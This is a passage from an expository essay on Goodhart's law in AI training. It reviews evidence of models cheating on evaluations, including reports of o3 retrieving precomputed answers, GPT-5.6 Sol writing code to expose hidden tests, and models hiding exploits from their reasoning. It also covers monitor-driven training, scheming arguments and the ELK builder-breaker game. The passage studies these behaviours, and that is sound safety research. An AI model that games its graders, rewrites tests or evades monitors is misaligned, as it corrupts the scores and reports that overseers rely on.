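Every row uses the same model and runs, and only the scoring changes. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, so every run on those tasks must have included a cheating attempt. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also judged, from other evidence, that the model was not significantly better at software and research than its rivals, so a large increase in capability probably does not explain the unusual rate of cheating. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect the rate.

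Cheating seems especially common on long tasks. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. Because this is a share of successes, it can rise when exploits become more common or when honest successes become rarer, as in the example of the much harder task. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models tried, sometimes successfully, to compromise third-party systems during evaluations, so the behaviour is not confined to simulated targets.

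These observations show that exploits exist and that current models use them, but not how quickly exploitation grows with optimization pressure. To measure that rate, an experimenter would have to hold the model, tasks and grader constant and vary only the number of attempts or the amount of training. A separate experiment would compare models of different capability at the same number of attempts. *SpecBench* comes closest to measuring the rate because it follows the gap over successive search steps, but that gap includes ordinary failures as well as exploits.

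### When extremal failure becomes adversarial

In extremal Goodhart, a search can find the grader's errors without any information about where they are. The failure becomes adversarial when the system works out what the grader checks, predicts where the grader will be wrong and writes an answer that exploits the error, so it no longer has to find exploits by chance.

This change defeats some defences that work against indifferent search. If a filter catches 99% of exploits, for example, a model that can tell which kinds the filter misses will use those.

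Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a progression that leads to this point:

1. A model exaggerates surface features that tend to earn high scores, such as length or a deferential tone.
2. It invents plausible reasoning for an answer, which a grader that checks only the answer can't distinguish from real reasoning.
3. It treats the grader as something to manipulate, and exploits that grader's particular blind spots.
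4. It interferes with the environment in which the grading takes place, for example by rewriting the tests.

They expect models to move through these levels as their capabilities increase. The published cases they survey illustrate each level but can't show that capability alone causes the progression.

Some current behaviour already looks adversarial. In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program, but o3 planned to retrieve the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered no in all ten trials, though on some other tasks it reliably claimed that its exploits were what the user wanted. Ignorance could explain why an older game-playing agent exploited a score, since it had no concept of what its designers intended, but it doesn't explain the same behaviour in a model that can correctly describe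 its own plan as unwanted.

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and some of the model's intermediate submissions contained code meant to reveal hidden tests. What such a submission reveals can guide the model's next attempt, so it is more than another draw from a distribution.

The compiler from *SpecBench* combines both kinds of failure. Codex could write its table of answers only because it treated the tests as separate from the task. The outer search program did not make this distinction and kept the version with the higher score. A search that only compares scores can therefore select an exploit that another system designed with the grader in mind.

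Visible reasoning is an unreliable way to tell the two apart. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, and it often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. But AISI found that models often did not reason about their cheating in their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem, and did not reliably admit to it when asked.

A system that targets the grader's errors is trying to get a high score, not necessarily to produce a bad result. Unlike a saboteur, it would presumably have no reason to avoid honest work that scored as well for the same effort. But it can adapt to a defence, as a human attacker can, and this ability alone can justify worst-case testing of the grader.

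The ability to cheat does not always lead to cheating. METR pays people to attempt its tasks, with a bonus for high scores, and knows of only one who exploited a task the way the models do, though people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. Capability determines which exploits a system can find, while its goals and habits affect whether it uses them. In METR's tests of o3, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. It still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said the work would help scientists with real research.

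### Whether graders improve faster

Developers improve graders as well as models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger policies did not overoptimize more than smaller ones, while a larger reward model or more preference data reduced overoptimization. If that pattern held generally, scaling policies and reward models together would reduce exploitation.

Improving the test environment can also reduce exploits. In Thaman's benchmark, simple hardening cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering success on the tasks. About one exploit in eight remained, so one such improvement would offset an eightfold rise in how often a model produces exploits. Offsetting the rise from one in a billion to one in a thousand would take between six and seven of them, if each removed the same share of the remaining exploits. Later improvements would probably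 remove less, because developers tend to find the obvious exploits first.

More thorough tests don't always help. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined several features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Better tests seem to help an agent that can do the work but has had no reason to, while an agent that can't may fit the larger set of tests just as narrowly.

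No published experiment appears to compare the two rates of improvement directly. Graders may keep up in some fields, since checking a proof or running a program can be much easier than writing one. But if Marklund and colleagues are right that a safe proxy for a highly capable agent needs a prohibitive amount of information, graders would eventually fall behind on open-ended tasks. A grader built from a similar model may also make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that when developers keep adjusting a model and its grader to each other, the two can end up with the same blind spots, and then a rising score and fewer detected exploits would both be misleading.

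How developers respond to exploits also affects the outcome. METR recommended in 2025 that developers use a monitor to find exploits and then repair the scoring function, instead of punishing the model whenever the monitor catches it. Suppose half of a model's exploits are crude and half are subtle, and the monitor catches 95% of the crude ones and 20% of the subtle ones. If training eliminated exactly the exploits that the monitor catches, it would remove 57.5% of them. The monitor would then detect none of the remaining exploits, 94% of which would be subtle.

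METR found the overt cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could detect bad behaviour and that OpenAI had not trained the model to hide such behaviour in its chain of thought. If a later model cheated much less, METR would want to know whether it had become more honest or better at avoiding detection. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

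## Whether gradient descent selects models in this way

In most of the cases so far, a search chose among outputs, such as answers, plans or programs, whereas training chooses among the models that a network could become. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network's weights in small steps meant to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples. A low loss here corresponds to a high proxy score. The true goal is good behaviour on inputs outside the training data, and an exploit is a low-loss model that behaves badly on those inputs.

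In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) give the example of an image classifier that learns to associate insects with the leaves behind them. It does well on ordinary photographs, so its loss is low, but it may fail when an insect appears against another background. Maier and colleagues expect such failures to persist in larger models, because far more models fit any finite dataset than are right everywhere.

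An adversary would pick the worst of the models that fit the training data. If gradient descent is instead unaffected by how models behave outside that data, the result depends on which low-loss models it tends to reach.

### A game between a builder and a breaker

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the builder-breaker analysis mentioned earlier as a game. Each time the builder proposes a training method, the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail and a bad model it could produce there. The builder can argue that the situation is implausible, but has to propose something else if that argument fails.

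Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The network must represent the tampering in some form to predict the video. The builder therefore proposes training an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers, but only for situations simple enough for them to understand.

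The breaker points out that two different reporters fit these answers. A direct translator converts the network's information about the vault into terms people use. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. They agree in simple situations, so they have the same loss. When a sophisticated plan removes the diamond but leaves the video looking normal, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that nothing is wrong.

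The builder can add data on which the two reporters disagree. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then supply the correct answer. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer gives a wrong answer, and its loss rises.

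The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter also fits the new data, but it fails if the AI exploits a weakness that no human understands. The builder can then give people AI assistants to improve their understanding. The breaker's next reporter reasons as well as people with such assistants can, but it still misses whatever they can't understand. Each of the builder's changes makes a good model do better in training than a bad one that had previously done equally well, and the breaker looks for another bad model that matches the good one.

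The breaker doesn't have to show that training would probably produce the bad model. Christiano and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the network reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of events linked by probabilities. They hold that a training method must work in this case however unlikely it is. They also say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from ARC, the research center where they developed the game, says such situations "may or may not come up in practice". A win for the breaker therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but doesn't show how often it would fail.

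### Why assume the worst without an adversary

Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that works for human-level AI might stop working soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. They also think the worst case may be easier to study than the realistic one, because a breaker can defeat a bad proposal on paper with a simplified example, before anyone runs an experiment.

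Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst, most of which don't depend on having an opponent. One is that a method that is secure in the worst case is also secure in milder conditions. Cryptographers assume for this reason that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does. Another is that effort tends to matter most when success and failure are about equally likely, so someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may do more good by preparing for conditions worse than they expect.

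Working on unlikely problems can also make sense when there are many of them and all must be avoided. If 100 independent problems each have a 1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 63%.

None of these reasons implies that gradient descent will find the worst model. Shlegeris writes that gradient descent is not optimizing against the developers, so what matters is how common bad models are among those it might produce. If half of them were safe, gradient descent would have a one-in-two chance of producing a safe one. A trained model with a harmful aim is different, because it may look for ways past its overseers. Shlegeris thinks researchers often confuse the two situations, and says he had noticed the mistake in his own thinking only days before.

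The difference affects how much a partial fix helps. If training only sometimes produces a harmful model, a change that prevents nine in ten of those cases cuts the risk by 90%. But a harmful model that already exists can search for whatever the fix misses, just as an attacker who knows which exploits a filter lets through can use those.

### Counting the models that fit

Even if gradient descent doesn't favor bad models, it could usually produce them because most of the available models are bad. Joe Carlsmith sets out an argument of this kind in a report on scheming. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to do this, while a model that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, "more" of the possible models that do well in training are schemers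 than non-schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They apply the same reasoning to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. A function that fits the examples can give any of the 19,999 possible sums as its answer to each other problem. If all such functions were equally likely, the chance of getting the next ten problems right would be about 1 in 10⁴³. Yet networks trained on these examples generalize to new problems.

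Ordinary training avoids the bad functions even though networks can represent them. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for mistakes on a separate set of data. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on the test data, where chance is 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although many of the bad networks had weights close to those it passed through. Training therefore found bad functions easily when the loss rewarded bad behaviour, but not when the only goal was low loss on the training data.

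Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one lists the possibilities. A 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which one draws an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one chooses the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

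For a neural network, counting functions and counting weight settings give very different results. In a network with 20 weights, each either on or off, a rule that depends on only five of them leaves the other 15 free, so 32,768 settings produce it. Only one setting produces a rule that needs all 20. Counting functions would make the two rules equally likely, but random weights would produce the simpler one 32,768 times as often.

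In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, defenders of counting arguments replied that a count correctly predicts that networks generalize if it gives simple functions their proper weight, and that such a count may still favour schemers. One commenter argued that "have some goal" is a very short specification, and that a schemer with any goal at all would give the right answers in training. The commenter contrasted this with an overfitted network, which needs a longer specification because it has to store each answer.

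The same commenter granted that deception takes extra computation, since a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. The ability to plan a long deception is also complex, but whether this counts against schemers depends on whether a powerful AI would have that ability anyway. The commenter thought it would, while Belrose and Pope think such chains of reasoning would be hard for networks to implement. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

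Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible schemers settles very little without the probability of each one. If each schemer is a billion times less likely than the benign model, a million of them are together 1,000 times less likely, but a trillion are 1,000 times more likely. Their evidence from addition doesn't supply that probability. It shows that networks can generalize to new problems of the same type, whereas a schemer would differ from a benign model only when it judged that it could safely act on its own goal.

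Listing the possibilities differently can't settle the matter either. One commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* argued that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of possible goals under almost any reasonable way of listing them. The post's author replied that very few of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The author accepts that counting gives some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers train these systems.

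Belrose and Pope's case against scheming also leaves most of the concern about searching over outputs intact. They imagine a hospital system that samples many surgical plans from a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, with enough samples, the system would choose something like having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to choose blackmail or hacking, because plans that mention these wouldn't get the classifier's most extreme scores. The chosen plan would be useless to patients even though nothing in the system would be trying to hurt them.

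### Ties and advantages in loss

A simple calculation shows when lower loss favours bad models. Treat training as Bayesian updating, in which each kind of model starts with some probability and gains or loses with each example according to how well it predicts the label. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so the unit is again the nat. If the bad kind's loss is lower by an average of δ nats per example, then after m examples

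log(odds of bad) = log(starting odds of bad) + m × δ.

Suppose benign models start 1,000 to 1 ahead. The table shows the odds after 10,000 examples.

| Loss advantage of the bad kind, per example | Odds after 10,000 examples |
|---|---|
| −0.001 nats | 22 million to 1 for benign |
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for benign |
| 0.001 nats | 22 to 1 for bad |
| 0.002 nats | 485,000 to 1 for bad |

If the two kinds of model fit the data equally well, more data doesn't change the odds between them. But if the bad kind fits better by a thousandth of a nat per example, which is far too small to notice on any one example, its odds grow by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 examples. If the good kind starts out favored by a thousand to one, the bad kind becomes more likely after about 6,900 examples. Starting odds of a million to one would only double that number, because each example adds a fixed amount to the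 logarithm of the odds.

Optimizing the loss thus amplifies any advantage in loss, whatever behaviour comes with it. In the earlier worked example, the exploit had a higher proxy score than any ordinary output, so a strong search was bound to find it. But a bad model need not have a lower loss than a good one. When many models fit perfectly, training in this idealized form resembles a quantilizer, since it discards the models that don't fit and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged.

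Data can also break a tie in favour of the intended model. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes a 2023 study of goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent was trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. If running right loses 1 nat in each changed episode, and 2% of episodes are changed, the intended rule gains 0.02 nats per episode on average, which would erase a 1,000-to-1 lead for running right in about 350 episodes.

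Belrose and Pope discuss an older puzzle with the same structure. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how natural selection could produce frogs that aim at flies in particular, when a frog that snaps at any small black dot catches just as many. They answer that selection only needs to produce the right behaviour in the situations a frog is likely to meet. This is reassuring as long as those situations stay the same. If someone fills the pond with floating black beads, the frog that snaps at any black dot will no longer catch as many flies as the frog that aims at them.

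Longer training doesn't resolve a tie. Maier and colleagues divide a trained model's shortfall on real-world inputs into three parts. Optimization error arises because training stops before reaching the lowest possible training loss, estimation error because the training data are only a sample, and approximation error because no network can represent every function. More training steps can reduce the optimization error, but a tie comes from the limits of the data. Optimization error can also be negative, because a network whose training stops early may do better on new inputs than the one with the lowest training loss. Maier and colleagues incorrectly state that none of the three parts can be negative.

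Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization because nobody can tell in advance when harm will begin. The Bayesian calculation only partly supports this. When bad models fit better, stopping at 5,000 examples instead of 10,000 leaves benign models ahead by about 7 to 1. When both kinds fit equally well, stopping early doesn't help, and when benign models fit better, it reduces their lead.

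### Errors in the labels

Labeling mistakes can favor the bad kind of model. Christiano and colleagues note that a human simulator reproduces people's mistakes, so it gets a lower loss than a direct translator whenever the data contains a mistaken answer. They mostly set this problem aside, because they see promising ways to handle it and because training could select the human simulator even with perfect labels.

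The size of the advantage is easy to estimate in an idealized case. Suppose that a share ε of yes-or-no labels is wrong, and that the human simulator predicts every one of those mistakes with certainty. The direct translator knows the truth and the error rate but not which labels are wrong, so it does best to give the true answer a probability of 1 − ε. Its average loss is then

−ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε).

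At an error rate of one in 10,000, this is 0.00102 nats, almost exactly the advantage in the earlier example. The table shows the odds for several error rates when direct translators start 1,000 to 1 ahead.

| Share of labels wrong | After 10,000 labels | After 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 27 to 1 for the simulator | about 10⁴¹ to 1 for the simulator |
| 1 in 100,000 | 290 to 1 for the translator | 270 to 1 for the simulator |
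| 1 in 1,000,000 | 860 to 1 for the translator | 230 to 1 for the translator |

A larger dataset therefore needs a lower error rate. Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest that a reporter that learns from 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. For a billion examples, they consider an error rate of about one in a billion.

Only predictable mistakes have this effect. If the labeller makes a random error, the human simulator can't predict it either, so both reporters incur the same loss. In this idealized case, random errors in 1% of labels would not change the odds, but predictable misjudgements in 0.01% would reverse them. Ranking the two datasets by overall label accuracy would therefore put the worse one first.

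Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the simulator's advantage. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that an alternative is better, so that the direct translator would lose nothing on doubtful cases. A second AI could point out how the person might be mistaken, so that the person could decline to give a label. Developers could also look for the few examples with unusually large influence on the reporter and recheck them. Even if the simulator's advantage reaches zero, the starting odds still decide which of the two gradient descent selects.

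### Does training behave like Bayesian updating?

Chris Mingard and colleagues tested the Bayesian picture in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small random batch of examples.) They estimated how often training arrived at a given function, meaning a particular set of answers on the test data. They compared this with the estimated probability that randomly drawn weights would give the same function, given that the weights fit the training data. The two probabilities were strongly correlated across a range of networks and datasets, and the likely functions made few errors.

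These results suggest that the benign models' lead comes mostly from how networks turn weights into functions, as in the example with 20 weights, and less from anything special about gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues did also find smaller differences between the two probabilities that depended on the settings of the training method. The results also support Belrose and Pope's claim that some low-loss functions are far more likely than others. But such experiments provide little evidence about functions so rare that no training run reached them, and a breaker worries about exactly this kind of case, where one training run in a million produces an unsafe model.

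The result of the Bayesian calculation depends only on the starting odds and the data. The result of gradient descent also depends on the weights it starts from, and *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) showed that bad starting weights can make the result much worse. Liu and colleagues first trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels, adding copies of each picture with some pixels blanked out. The labels had no pattern to learn, so the networks had to memorize them. Liu and colleagues then continued training with the correct labels and compared these networks with ones trained from ordinary random weights.

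They used four types of network and four collections of images. The table gives test accuracy for a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. L2 regularization penalizes large weights, and data augmentation adds shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Momentum makes each training step continue partly in the direction of earlier ones.

| Added to plain gradient descent | Random start | Start from memorized random labels |
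|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| L2 regularization | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain gradient descent, both networks classified every training picture correctly, but their test accuracy differed by 29 percentage points, and in other combinations the gap reached about 40 points. So low training loss alone didn't determine how well the network generalized. With all three additions, the bad start made no difference.

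Liu and colleagues mostly credit regularization, which makes complicated models look worse throughout training and so guides the search away from them. Their own results only loosely support this explanation. Momentum doesn't penalize complicated models, but it nearly closed the gap on its own, while L2 regularization and data augmentation each left a gap of about four points.

They also measured how far the weights moved relative to their final size. From the bad start, plain gradient descent moved them by about 0.2 times that size, compared with about 0.9 from a random start, so it seems to have repaired the bad network just enough to fit the new labels. With all three additions, the ratio from the bad start was 12. This does not by itself show that the networks escaped to a distant region, because L2 regularization shrinks the weights, and dividing by a smaller final size inflates the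 ratio. Weights that kept their direction and shrank to a thirteenth of their size would also give a ratio of 12. The recovery in test accuracy is much better evidence that the networks escaped.

Even the damaged network was far from the worst model that fitted the training pictures. Random guessing among ten categories would score 10%, and the worst function that fitted the training pictures would get every test picture wrong. The starting point was in effect adversarial, but plain gradient descent did not select for errors on the test pictures and only moved from there to a nearby model that fitted the training pictures.

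### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Developers don't normally begin by teaching a network random labels, so a more practical concern is how much low-loss models differ under ordinary training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models on the same data by the same method, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed more on stress tests, such as pixelated photographs or images of the eye from a type of camera missing from the training data.

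In these real examples, the models effectively tied on the ordinary test, so choosing the one with the best score would have amounted to picking at random with respect to the stress tests. Changing the seed gave a range of stress-test results, whereas an adversary would have produced the weakest model every time. A developer who knew which conditions mattered could test for them and keep a better model, but a stress test only covers conditions that someone has thought of.

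The experiments by Mingard, Liu and D'Amour and their colleagues are five to seven years old, and they measured errors on particular tasks, not the pursuit of hidden goals. Liu and colleagues' design is still relevant to today's language models, because developers train these in stages, each starting from the weights the last one produced. If an early stage leaves a model with a bad tendency, and the model can fit the later data equally well with or without it, later training may not remove it. A comparable experiment would give several copies of a language model different bad tendencies, put them all through the same later training until their losses matched, and then compare their behaviour on inputs the training had not covered.
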